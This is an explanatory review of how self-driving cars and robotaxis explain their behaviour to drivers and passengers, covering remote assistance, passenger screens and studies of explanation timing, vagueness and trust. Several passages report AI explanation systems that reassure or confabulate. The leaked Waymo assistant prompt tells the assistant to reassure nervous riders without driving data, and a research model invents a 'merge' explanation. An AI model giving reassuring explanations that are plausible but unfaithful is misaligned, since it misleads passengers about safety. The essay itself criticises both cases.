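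Even the drivers keenest to theorise about their cars could not explain phantom braking with confidence. One guessed that the camera might be picking up an optical illusion of a hole in the road, then admitted that he had no idea. Another suspected the shadows of overpasses. Her theory matches many of the complaints to NHTSA, and she could partly test it by noting whether the car brakes at the same overpass on cloudy days. But a software update might change the behaviour before she had enough examples, and the first driver said that phantom braking came in "bouts".

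The manufacturer has records that could settle such questions, but drivers see little of that information. Only one of the 16 drivers could share her car's logs with the researchers, which she could do because of a Californian privacy law. Another driver pressed a button to send recordings to Tesla's engineers whenever his car jerked at the gravel road to his home. The car eventually improved there, but he never learned whether his recordings had helped.

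Perry and Ammari did not compare the drivers' theories with the cars' logs, so their study shows how drivers reason but not how often they are right. Thirteen of the 16 participants were men, and the researchers recruited largely through social media and at charging stations, which may have attracted enthusiasts. Owners who think less about their cars may have simpler theories or none.

### Remote assistants

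A robotaxi without a safety driver can still get help from a remote assistant, who usually knows even less than a safety driver would about the last few seconds. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's assistants don't watch cars continuously. They answer questions a car sends when its software needs more information, and the software can reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which gave over 400,000 rides a week. Even if all 70 were busy every minute of the week, they would average less than two minutes per ride.

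Remote assistants have some advantages over a safety driver. They don't have to stay vigilant through hours of uneventful driving, and the car may already have stopped when they get a question. But they join in the middle of a scene and must notice and understand everything relevant through the car's cameras, while the wording of the question draws their attention to one detail.

Remote assistance can fail, as it did in Austin, Texas, on 12 January. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo car stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms, then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Four other vehicles had already passed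 the bus, which might have made it look as if traffic was free to go. NTSB hasn't yet determined the cause or described what the assistant could see.

Delay is an unlikely explanation. Waymo puts the typical one-way delay at 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad, and neither would matter much for a stationary car. Delay would matter more if assistants drove the cars, as Tesla's can at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a survey of seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. At that speed, a car travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, which is a potentially dangerous delay for remote driving, according to research the office cites. Tesla did not disclose its delays. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has never driven its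 cars remotely on US roads, though some staff could prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 mph.

All seven companies told Markey's office that their cars would reject dangerous advice, but the Austin case suggests that this protection is limited. A car can reject an answer that conflicts with what its software has already established, but it requests help when the software hasn't established enough. None of the companies would disclose how often their cars need help, so outsiders can't calculate how often the answers are wrong.

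In late 2025, before the Austin case, Waymo updated its software to correct how its cars behaved around school buses. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether that fix was adequate, because most of the violations it was reviewing had happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has improved the cars further and has received no citations since March.

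Remote assistance also depends on the software detecting that the car needs help. In Tempe, the software predicted until 1.5 seconds before impact that the pedestrian would stay out of the car's way. If the software in a driverless car made the same mistake, nothing would trigger a request for help, and no assistant would be watching.

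## What passengers are told, and when

An explanation can help a passenger in a driverless car decide whether to sit back, change the destination, ask the car to stop, call support or get out. It can't help them prevent a crash, because they have no brake pedal or steering wheel. Suppose a robotaxi stops halfway along a street for one of three reasons, all of which feel the same from the back seat. If it is waiting for a delivery van to move, the passenger can go on reading. If the software has failed, they should call support. If police have closed the road and the destination is 100 metres away, they may prefer to walk.

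*Robotaxis Aren't Always A Smooth Ride* (Hively, 2026) reports that some riders have experienced sudden stops, wrong turns and crashes. The companies' advice for these situations can be confusing. In its *Rider Manual* (2025), Zoox asks riders to contact support immediately if the robotaxi stops unexpectedly, but on the next page it asks them to stay seated and wait until the car drives on or support contacts them. Either instruction could be right, depending on why the car stopped, and a short message on the screen could show riders which one to follow.

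### What robotaxis show and say

The table summarises what riders can see and do, based on Zoox's manual and website, Waymo's *In-car features*, Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* and Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi*.

| | Waymo | Zoox | Tesla Cybercab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip information on the screen | Route, arrival time and a picture of the surroundings | Route, location and arrival time | Trip progress and arrival time |
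| To end the ride early | Tap "Pull over" on the screen or in the app | Tap "Pull Over" on the screen or call support | Tap "Pull Over" on the screen or in the app |
| After an unexpected stop | Stay belted and contact support | Stay belted, then wait or contact support | Stay inside and contact support for help |

A request to pull over doesn't stop the car at once. Waymo's cars first look for a safe place, and Zoox's support staff speak to the riders to confirm the request. Zoox also has an emergency button above each row of seats, which calls the company, not 911.

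In Google Design's *Trusting Driverless Cars*, an interview from the early days of the service in Arizona, Waymo's Ryan Powell explains that the passenger screen shows the car's planned path in green and leaves out most of what the sensors pick up. It draws pedestrians and cyclists from lidar points, because riders liked seeing the figures' arms and legs move. Waymo tried the same for other vehicles, but lidar reflects only off the sides that face the car, so the vehicles looked half-finished. The designers worried that this would make riders doubt the technology, so they switched to flat blue rectangles.

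The rectangles make the display more plausible and hide a gap in the lidar data. They may still show fairly accurately what the planner uses, since perception software usually estimates a complete outline for each vehicle.

The screen also shows short messages about what the car is doing. In an example from Waymo (2019), a rider whose car has stopped for longer than usual sees "yielding to pedestrians" and can find those pedestrians in the picture. Waymo used sound sparingly, for instance when the car braked suddenly for something the rider couldn't see, and always with a message on the screen. Neither account describes how the software chooses the message. A message drawn from the planner's records could give the real reason for the stop, but software that simply looks for a pedestrian near a stopped car could cite one who had nothing to do with it.

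Newer cabins are designed more for rest. In Waymo's latest vehicle, the Ojai, a rider can turn on a Calm Mode that dims the screen and shows very little trip information, according to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026). Zoox's Chris Stoffel told The Next Web (2026) that the company wanted an interior that "doesn't demand a rider's attention". This suits an uneventful ride, but a rider using Calm Mode will have less information to explain what the car is doing when it behaves oddly.

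### The assistant that must not discuss the driving

In December 2025, news sites reported that Waymo was preparing a voice assistant with instructions not to comment on the car's driving. The reports were based on code that Wong extracted from Waymo's mobile app and described in *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here’s the System Prompt*. The code contained more than 1,200 lines of instructions for the unreleased assistant, which was based on Google's Gemini model.

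If a rider questions something the car has just done, the in-car assistant must never "speculate on, explain, confirm, deny, or comment on" it. The assistant should say that it can't analyse driving events, add a general statement about safety, and direct complaints to the feedback form in the app. Dataconomy (2025) describes a related instruction to keep the assistant's identity separate from the driving system, so it never says "I" when describing how the car sees the road.

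Wong's discovery doesn't show that this version ever ran in a car with riders. A Waymo spokesperson said at the time that such features might or might not reach riders. Waymo launched a beta version of an assistant in the Ojai in July 2026, and its announcement doesn't mention the rule. The company has changed at least one instruction, since the launched assistant accepts a spoken request to pull over, while the leaked version could only direct riders to the "Pull over" button.

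Waymo says the launched assistant has no access to real-time driving data, which is a good reason for the rule. If a rider asked why the car had braked, the assistant could only guess, and its guess would probably sound convincing. It would have even less information than a captioner, which at least receives the controller's decision. Waymo may also want to keep a chatbot's guesses out of disputes over crashes.

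Riders who want to know why the car has stopped get a line about safety being the top priority. Waymo could give them a more useful answer without letting the assistant speculate. The assistant could read out the message already on the screen, if there is one, and otherwise say that it has no explanation and offer to call support. This would need only a narrow link to the driving system.

The leaked instructions for nervous riders are harder to defend. If a rider says "That seems close", the assistant is supposed to acknowledge the feeling, then say that the car sees all around and is designed to keep a safe distance from everything it sees. But an assistant without driving data can't check whether the car passed too close. It would give the same reassurance after a near miss as after a false alarm, which works against calibrated trust.

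### How much to show

In *What and When to Explain?* (2023), Gwangbin Kim and colleagues tested visual explanations with passengers in real cars on the road, using mixed reality to add graphics to the view. The graphics showed what the system had detected, what it was paying attention to, or both. They appeared either all the time or only when the traffic looked risky.

Graphics that showed what the system had detected, but not why the car behaved as it did, improved passengers' trust, feeling of safety and awareness of the situation without adding to their mental load. The researchers also found that an estimate of traffic risk could be used to decide when to show an explanation, which would help passengers who felt overwhelmed.

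These results support using a screen like Waymo's to make passengers comfortable, but not to explain the driving. On Motional's track, such a screen would have reassured a passenger by displaying the cyclist, even though the planner failed to take the cyclist into account.

For *Don't Fail Me!* (2023), Tobias Schneider and colleagues surveyed 113 people online using a simulated driverless ride. They also ran a study with another eight people in which a hidden person played the car's conversational interface. More transparency improved the experience and made people more willing to accept the car. But when the car failed, extra information could create what the researchers call an information dilemma. Presumably, a passenger who learns that the car misread a sign is relieved to have a reason but alarmed that the car can make that mistake.

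Hiding a failure would keep passengers calm, but they might need to know about it to decide whether to end the ride. A sensible compromise is to tell them the consequence first ("stopped, support is checking") and explain the cause to anyone who asks.

### Before or after the manoeuvre

*Look who's talking now*, a 2019 University of Michigan simulator experiment by Na Du and colleagues, is the standard reference on the timing of explanations. Its 32 participants each experienced four versions of an automated car. One gave no explanations, one explained each action beforehand, one explained it afterwards, and one explained it beforehand and then let the participant approve or reject it.

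People preferred and trusted the car more when it explained beforehand, but the researchers found no difference in anxiety or mental workload. This matters for robotaxis because passengers can do little with an explanation besides stay calm. With 32 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect on anxiety, but it doesn't support the idea that an early explanation calms people down.

Explanations can help passengers even after the ride. In *Explain Yourself!*, from 2021, Schneider and colleagues used a driving simulator and a mobile app to explain a driverless car's behaviour during the ride, after it, or both. Explanations at either time turned a negative experience into a neutral one, and giving them at both times had no detectable further benefit. The researchers suggest that people felt more in control. An explanation after the ride might affect whether a passenger books another.

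### Speaking now, later or not at all

In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) asked whether a car should announce an event at all. They put 41 people in the front passenger seat of a driverless car simulated in virtual reality. The participants watched the road, did a counting task on a phone with breaks for advertisements, or watched an uninterrupted video on the phone.

Each participant rode with two versions of the car. One announced every event immediately. For the other, selective version, the researchers had decided in advance whether each event would be announced immediately, after 20 seconds or not at all. Participants then rated the car's communication from 1 to 7. In the table, the first number in each pair is for the version that announced every event, and the second is for the selective one.

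| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective car | Appropriate | Interrupting | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 4.66 / 4.46 | 3.68 / 1.49 | 4.71 / 2.39 |
| Work zone | Watching the road | Silent | 4.37 / 4.61 | 3.90 / 1.63 | 3.85 / 2.51 |
| Emergency vehicle | Phone task with breaks | Spoke at once | 6.05 / 6.07 | 1.90 / 2.46 | 5.88 / 5.93 |
| Later arrival time | Phone task with breaks | Waited 20 s | 4.17 / 5.20 | 4.02 / 2.56 | 3.98 / 4.22 |
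| Blocked drop-off point | Video | Waited 20 s | 4.05 / 5.00 | 4.34 / 2.51 | 5.10 / 4.78 |
| Mild slowdown | Video | Silent | 3.68 / 5.20 | 4.39 / 2.20 | 3.56 / 2.44 |

Participants found the delayed messages more appropriate, less interrupting and not significantly less useful. Both messages were about the trip and were still useful 20 seconds later. A reason for braking goes out of date much faster, so this result doesn't conflict with Du's finding in favour of early explanations.

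People found a silent car less interrupting, but silence seemed clearly more appropriate only for the mild slowdown. When a pedestrian crossed in full view, participants still rated the announcement as fairly useful. One explained that a message about an event "confirms that the car noticed the event too", while another saw no need for the car to narrate things that were obvious through the windscreen.

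The study's messages were recorded in advance and always correct, so they gave better confirmation than a real car's messages might.

The emergency vehicle provides a rough check on the ratings, because both cars delivered the same message at the same moment. Participants still rated the message slightly more interrupting from the selective car, by 0.56 points, perhaps because a voice stands out more in a car that seldom speaks. The differences for delay and silence were larger, at about 1.5 to 2.3 points, so this contrast alone is unlikely to explain them.

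Participants' pupils also widened more during the pedestrian crossing when the car said nothing. Hamid and colleagues take this as a sign that people kept paying attention to the road without narration. But pupils also widen under stress, so some passengers may have been worrying about whether the car would stop.

On average, participants trusted the two cars' decisions about when to speak almost equally (4.95 and 4.96). But people who already trusted self-driving cars rated the selective car's communication as more appropriate, while people who distrusted them preferred the car that always spoke. The correlation was 0.79, so prior trust accounted for about 62% of the variation in this preference. A single setting tuned to the average would therefore suit neither group well.

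Each event was paired with only one activity and one selective response, so it is unclear whether silence suited the mild slowdown because the event was minor or because the participant was watching a video. All 41 participants were between 19 and 30, and 33 had no experience of automated vehicles. They also had a front-seat view, whereas robotaxi passengers often sit in the back, and some of Zoox's seats face away from the direction of travel. It would therefore often be wrong to keep the car silent on the assumption that the passenger can see a pedestrian.

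### Why one setting won't suit everyone

Obvious traits are a poor guide to what a rider needs to know. The studies reviewed in *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* found no significant difference in average trust between younger and older adults. Personality and prior knowledge were better predictors, but a car can't observe either when someone gets in. People high in neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and negative emotion, viewed self-driving cars less favourably, and negative news about accidents could also reduce trust.

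The system can have access to a passenger's trip history. The leaked Waymo instructions included one for a sample rider who had taken 732 trips. A first-time rider may want to know why the car is waiting at an empty junction, but a rider with that many trips has probably seen it do so many times. Experience with normal driving helps less in rare events, so even a frequent rider may want a full explanation when the car pulls over unexpectedly.

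The simplest solution is to let passengers choose how much they hear. Waymo's *Accessibility features* lists three levels of spoken detail: "Descriptive" for full narration, "All" as the standard and "Reduced" for the minimum. Any rider can select one before booking. One When2Talk participant asked for much the same thing, a system that briefly acknowledges important events and offers a quieter setting.

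For some passengers, how a message is delivered matters more than how much detail it gives. A blind passenger can't see a traffic queue ahead or a written message about it, so without speech they have only the car's movement and the sounds of the street to go on. A deaf passenger misses spoken messages, so Waymo's screens display the text of spoken trip updates. Someone absorbed in a phone call may miss both speech and text. Using both reaches the most people, but the speech interrupts passengers who don't need it.

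Riders' accounts suggest that designers still overlook some basic information. Evinced, a company that sells accessibility tools, describes a test of a Zoox car with a blind rider, Lucy Greco. She had no obvious way to find the button that started the trip. The only Braille label was on the emergency call button, and reading it with her fingers placed a call. A reviewer on AppleVis, a website for blind users of Apple products, describes a ride where a sighted person had set the destination and the blind riders didn't know where they were going, which they needed to know before a reason for each manoeuvre could be useful to them.

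### Questions and commands

A system that answers questions could spare designers some of these choices, since riders would get details only when they asked. Riders might also want to give orders. The leaked Waymo instructions required the assistant to refuse requests such as "Go faster" and then offer to check the arrival time.

Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026), in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, designed a car that would accept such requests. A language model sorts what the passenger says into "fast", "comfort" or "stop" and asks them to confirm the choice. Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning then control the speed. A second language model checks whether the car's action conflicts with the request, as it might if the car slowed down for a traffic light after the passenger had asked it to hurry. If there is a conflict, a third language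 model writes a sentence or two to explain why.

The researchers tested the system only in simulation and report no tests with passengers. The car had no collisions in 25 simulated drives with each driving style. The request to go faster made little difference to its speed, which averaged 4.51 metres per second in fast mode and 4.40 in comfort mode. That would save about 28 seconds on a 5-kilometre trip. The request mainly made the car follow the vehicle ahead more closely, reducing the average gap from 6.4 seconds to 3.0.

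The first language model classified 32 of 33 sample requests correctly and mistook the other, a request to stop, for a request for comfort. The confirmation question lets the passenger correct this error, but in an emergency it also delays the stop. A safer design would start slowing the car at once and ask for confirmation while braking.

Like a captioner, the model that writes the explanations has no information about how the driving network reached its decision. It receives the request, the car's action and a summary of the surroundings, and is instructed to pick the most safety-relevant reason nearby and to sound reassuring. If the car braked for no good reason within 50 metres of a traffic light, the passenger would probably be told that it braked for the light.

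In one example from Braoui and colleagues, the car explained that it was "accelerating a bit to smoothly merge with traffic ahead". But the simulated road had a single lane in each direction, and the car could only change its speed, so it had no merge to make. The researchers judged the explanations by reading them and present this one as a success. A passenger looking out of the window might have noticed the mistake, but one reading a phone would probably have believed the explanation.

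When a passenger tells the simulated car to stop, it halts as soon as it can, wherever it is, but a Waymo or Zoox car asked to pull over keeps driving until it finds a safe place. A frightened passenger may mistake this delay for a refusal, so the car should at least confirm that it has accepted the request and show where it plans to stop.

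## When explanations raise trust the car has not earned

Researchers often judge an explanation by how much it raises trust, partly because trust is easy to ask about. But an explanation can make people trust a car more without making the car safer or helping them notice its mistakes.

### How researchers measure trust

Questionnaires are the most common way to ask people about trust, according to the review *Trust evaluation of automated vehicles*. Some researchers use them only before and after a drive. For *TRUCE-AV* (2025), a dataset from a driving simulator, participants also rated their trust from 1 to 10 during the drives, usually just after something happened on the road. They gave ten ratings in the first drive and seven in the second, while a camera tracked their gaze and facial expressions. Ratings during a drive link a change in trust to a particular event, but they can distract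 a driver from the road.

Researchers also infer trust from behaviour, such as how often drivers take over, how much they watch the road and whether they are willing to ride. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) counted how often people changed their own predictions to match a model's. All of these behaviours can have other causes. A driver may take over because she enjoys driving, and a passenger may ride in a car he distrusts because it is cheap.

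*Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation* (2025) shows how hard behaviour can be to interpret. All 25 drivers used the same simulated car, but some received instructions for a Level 2 system and others for a Level 3 system. The researchers scored hand position from 1 (resting off the wheel) to 5 (at the top of the wheel) and treated higher scores as a sign of lower trust. The Level 2 group averaged 3.60 and the Level 3 group 2.45, but the two groups did not differ significantly in the trust they reported on questionnaires.

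The researchers conclude that questionnaires may miss part of what drivers feel. But they had told the Level 2 group to keep their hands on the wheel, so the gap may only show that people followed instructions. In the Level 3 group, drivers who reported less distrust held their hands higher, the opposite of what the scoring assumes.

### Trust that matches the car

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Relying on a machine is a behaviour, and it depends on workload and people's confidence in their own skill as well as on trust.

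Their examples show what can happen when trust isn't calibrated. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted its navigation system too much and failed to intervene when it malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In paper mills, some operators trusted automatic controllers too little and rejected them, although the controllers could have helped.

Lee and See use a separate term, resolution, for how much trust changes when the machine's performance changes. A driver can have poor resolution even if their average trust is about right. Trust can also be specific to one function, so a driver might rely on the car to stay in its lane but not to stop for cyclists.

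Lee and See therefore advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". NatCen, a British research institute, reviewed the evidence for the UK Department for Transport and found that drivers overestimated what driver-assistance systems could do, and that misplaced trust made them less attentive and slower to respond.

However, a high trust score is not always a bad sign. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine's performance. We can't tell from a score alone whether someone has done so.

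### One hundred manoeuvres

Suppose a car makes 100 manoeuvres, 90 sound and 10 faulty. A safety driver accepts a manoeuvre by letting the car continue and rejects it by taking over. Without explanations, the driver can't tell sound manoeuvres from faulty ones and accepts 70% of each.

A driver judges correctly by accepting a sound manoeuvre or rejecting a faulty one. A persuasive explanation raises acceptance of both sound and faulty manoeuvres to 90%. An informative explanation also raises acceptance of sound manoeuvres to 90%, but lowers acceptance of faulty ones to 30%.

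| | Sound accepted | Faulty accepted | Total accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 63 | 7 | 70 | 66 |
| Persuasive explanation | 81 | 9 | 90 | 82 |
| Informative explanation | 81 | 3 | 84 | 88 |
| Driver accepts everything | 90 | 10 | 100 | 90 |

If researchers measured only acceptance, they would choose the persuasive explanation, even though drivers who see it accept three times as many faulty manoeuvres as drivers who see the informative one. Counting correct judgements would also be misleading, because most manoeuvres are sound, and a driver who accepted everything would be right more often than one who saw the informative explanation.

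Rejecting a sound manoeuvre usually wastes a little time, while accepting a faulty one may cause a crash. If accepting a faulty manoeuvre does *w* times as much harm as rejecting a sound one, the total harm is 27 + 7*w* without explanations, 9 + 9*w* with the persuasive explanation and 9 + 3*w* with the informative one. The persuasive explanation therefore does more harm than giving no explanation when *w* exceeds 9.

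A study can reveal this difference only if the car makes some faulty manoeuvres. If the car drives well throughout, both explanations raise acceptance to 90% and look equally good. Tests of prediction, like those for CW-Net, can avoid this problem if they include the planner's mistakes. The two main studies of vague and wrong explanations included only sound driving.

### Vague explanations in an Oxford simulator

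Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, asked whether passengers feel safer when vague wording hides the car's perception errors. In a University of Oxford laboratory, 39 people each took three simulated rides in virtual-reality headsets, lasting about four to five minutes each. A voice announced what was nearby and why the car acted as it did.

On one ride, the explanations were vague, calling every traffic light a "traffic sign", every pedestrian a "road user", and everything from a bicycle to a van a "vehicle". On the other two, they were specific and exposed any mistakes in perception. On one of these rides, one of the 22 explanations was wrong, calling a car a van. On the other, 12 of the 24 were wrong, including one that described a green traffic light as switched off. The mistakes never affected the driving, which was lawful and free of collisions.

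Participants rated their feelings on seven-point scales after each ride. During the ride, they could press a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe.

| Explanations | Perceived safety | Anxiety | Wish to take over | Button presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 | 2.26 |
| Specific, 5% wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 | 1.64 |
| Specific, 50% wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 | 4.90 |

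The results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that vague explanations lowered feelings of safety. Perceived safety was only 0.04 points lower with vague explanations than with specific, mostly correct ones, and about a point higher than with error-filled ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. The clearest finding is that the error-filled explanations made people more anxious than either alternative.

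The effect on passengers' wish to take over is less certain. Omeiza and colleagues report a significant difference between rides with vague explanations and rides with error-filled ones, with a p-value of 0.017 after correcting for multiple comparisons. But the average ranks they print give a p-value of about 0.017 before that correction and 0.05 after it, so the result is borderline. In an earlier report, *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023), the Oxford group concluded more cautiously that the specificity of explanations might influence the wish to take over but not perceived safety or anxiety.

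The study still suggests why a company might prefer vague wording. "Vehicle ahead" is correct whether the perception system has correctly identified a van or mistaken it for a bus. If the errors don't affect the driving either, passengers cannot tell a car with 5% errors from one with 50%. One participant felt that general words showed a better understanding of the surroundings because they were correct. Six others found the vague explanations hard to understand.

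Passengers who became anxious about the labeling errors may have been reacting reasonably. Confusing a pedestrian with a cyclist made no difference in the simulator, but in Tempe the software's changing classifications contributed to its failure to predict where a pedestrian would go. If a car gets half of its labels wrong, people have good reason to trust it less, even after a smooth ride.

Each type of explanation had its own route through the simulated town, so some of the differences may come from the routes. Because the study also had no ride without explanations, it can't show whether any of them made people feel safer than silence would have.

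### Wrong explanations, identical driving

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested wrong explanations on a larger scale. They showed online videos of simulated drives, each 10 to 30 seconds long, to 232 people in the United States. Each person saw nine scenes, and each scene came in three versions with identical driving.

In one scene, the car braked for a pedestrian. The correct explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." A second version gave the right action but named a cyclist as the reason. A third was wrong about both, describing the car as merging right because of a cyclist. Participants gave ratings from 0 to 10 and chose whether they would rather rely on the car or take control in that situation.

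| Explanation | Comfort relying on the car | Would rely on the car | Satisfaction with explanation | Confidence in the driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4.59 | 37% | 6.38 | 5.16 |
| Wrong reason | 3.48 | 24% | 3.13 | 3.68 |
| Wrong action and reason | 2.71 | 16% | 2.20 | 2.84 |

Wrong explanations lowered people's confidence in the car's driving, even though the driving had not changed. Confidence fell by roughly another half a point when the wrongly announced action would have caused a crash if the car had carried it out. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found something similar with software that classifies images. People underestimated the software's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of the accuracy they had observed.

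The study's design may partly explain the size of the effect. Participants saw the same scene with three different explanations, which drew attention to the wording. Afterwards, they rated the accuracy of the explanations as more important to their decisions than the car's driving ability. The sample was also young (average age 23.6) and almost three-quarters female. The errors didn't significantly change participants' general trust in self-driving cars by the end of the session, although they felt they understood the cars' decisions less well.

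Whether people were right to lose confidence depends on where the explanation came from. If the planner also mistook the pedestrian for a cyclist, the wrong explanation is useful evidence of a fault. If a separate captioner made the mistake, the explanation is weak evidence about the driving. Kaufman and colleagues suggest separate indicators for the explanation system and the driving system so that riders can judge each one, but warn that these could mislead people if the two systems are connected. Tests on driving VLAs suggest that the text and the trajectory can be only weakly connected even when one model produces both.

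Participants could spot these errors because the explanations contradicted the video, so the study measured how people respond to implausible explanations, not unfaithful ones. Participants would probably have given a good rating to a false explanation that matched the view, such as "cyclist detected, stopping" on Motional's track, and a poor rating to a faithful one reporting that the car had detected a stopped car on an empty road. A company that tuned its explanations to these ratings could make them more plausible and less faithful.

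### Reasons with nothing in them

An explanation can also raise trust even if it contains no information. In an experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, researchers asked people at a library copier to let them go first. For a small job, 60% agreed when they heard no reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which gave them no new information.

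Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) described that experiment in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* and tested the idea on a mock nutrition app. Thirty people used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones and ten saw empty ones, such as a request for the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Two of the people who saw no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who saw empty explanations and all ten who saw real ones.

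Participants who saw explanations also made different choices. The app recommended a salad for lunch, against the mother's taste. Four people with empty explanations chose it, as did four with real ones, but nobody without an explanation did. The empty explanation for the meals also included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result, though, and that promise may have persuaded people more than the empty reason did.

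The study is only suggestive because it had ten people in each group, all from an IT background, and choosing lunch carries much less risk than riding in a car. But Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing real explanations with empty ones as well as with none, which would be a better way to test driving explanations too. If "Stopping because the car needs to stop" raised a passenger's trust as much as the real reason did, the increase would come from hearing any explanation at all.

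A display's appearance can persuade people in a similar way. Lee and See cite research in which pilots were more likely to follow a system's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. A passenger screen with carefully drawn cars and pedestrians may have the same effect, regardless of how the planner handles the real ones.

### Showing uncertainty

A car could instead display its confidence level, so that people know when to trust it less. In the example of 100 manoeuvres, suppose a low-confidence warning appears for 8 of the 10 faulty manoeuvres and 9 of the 90 sound ones. A safety driver who took over at every warning, and only then, would accept 2 faulty manoeuvres and reject 9 sound ones. But if the perception system classifies a shadow as a stopped car with high confidence, no warning will appear before the phantom braking.

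Omeiza and colleagues cite two encouraging experiments by Kunze and others with people supervising automation. In one, an animated heartbeat that showed the level of uncertainty helped operators calibrate their trust. In the other, a display at the edge of operators' vision reduced their workload and improved their takeovers. Lee and See describe a similar benefit for pilots, who divided their attention more appropriately when they knew that a prediction aid was only partly reliable.

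The more recent virtual-reality study by Luo and colleagues tested pedestrians rather than people in the car. The pedestrians viewed the car more positively when it displayed higher confidence. This is appropriate if the car is more likely to give way when it displays higher confidence. Otherwise, a company could win people's trust just by displaying a bigger number. A fair test would check whether cars that display 90% confidence are right about nine times in ten, and whether people respond differently when the cars are wrong.

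### Explanation or safety record

Many researchers think self-driving cars need explanations to win public acceptance. Atakishiyev and colleagues argue that without explanations, users trust the cars less and companies find it harder to deploy them widely. The experiments on timing support part of this view, since people trusted and preferred a car that explained its actions before taking them.

*To Explain or Not to Explain* adds evidence from a questionnaire about where people would sit in an ordinary car, a self-driving car without explanations, and a self-driving car with them. Some participants chose a different seat in the self-driving car without explanations than in the ordinary car, and 87.5% of them did so because they didn't fully trust the car and wanted to be able to take control. Some changed seats again when the car gave explanations, and 83.3% of them did so because they felt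 relieved and relaxed. These percentages leave out everyone who kept the same seat, and choosing a seat on a questionnaire is easier than sitting in a moving car.

Kaufman and colleagues' results also suggest that good driving is not enough to persuade people to rely on a self-driving car. Even when the driving was faultless and the explanations were correct, only 37% of choices favoured relying on the car. But participants had seen only short clips, many of them of dangerous situations, which were too little to establish a safety record.

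The opposing view is that trust should come from how safely the car drives, because explanations can soothe people without informing them. The experiments with empty reasons support this concern. The seat study and the timing experiment didn't compare real explanations with empty ones, so any reason may have worked. In *Trust in automated vehicles*, a review of research on driving automation, Walker, Forster and colleagues conclude that experience also plays a vital role in calibrating trust.

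One person's experience can't establish that a car is safe. Someone who takes 500 5-mile rides travels 2,500 miles. A car that crashed once every 2,500 miles on average would be extremely dangerous, but it would still have a 37% chance of completing all those rides without a crash. Passengers therefore need figures for the whole fleet, broken down by conditions such as darkness and rain. They also need to know whether the figures still apply after a software update.

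A good record helps passengers with their main decision, whether to get in, but is much less useful to a safety driver, who has to judge one manoeuvre at a time. A driver who learns that 90 out of 100 manoeuvres are sound has reason to accept more of them, but still can't tell which 10 are faulty. So even an honest record can have the same effect as the persuasive explanation.

Explanations are more useful to a safety driver if they show when the car is likely to fail. Lee and See report that small, unpredictable faults can damage trust more than large, constant ones, and that people will rely on a faulty machine if they know about the fault in advance. A driver who knows that the car tends to brake for shadows under bridges can prepare to press the accelerator there without losing trust in the car elsewhere.
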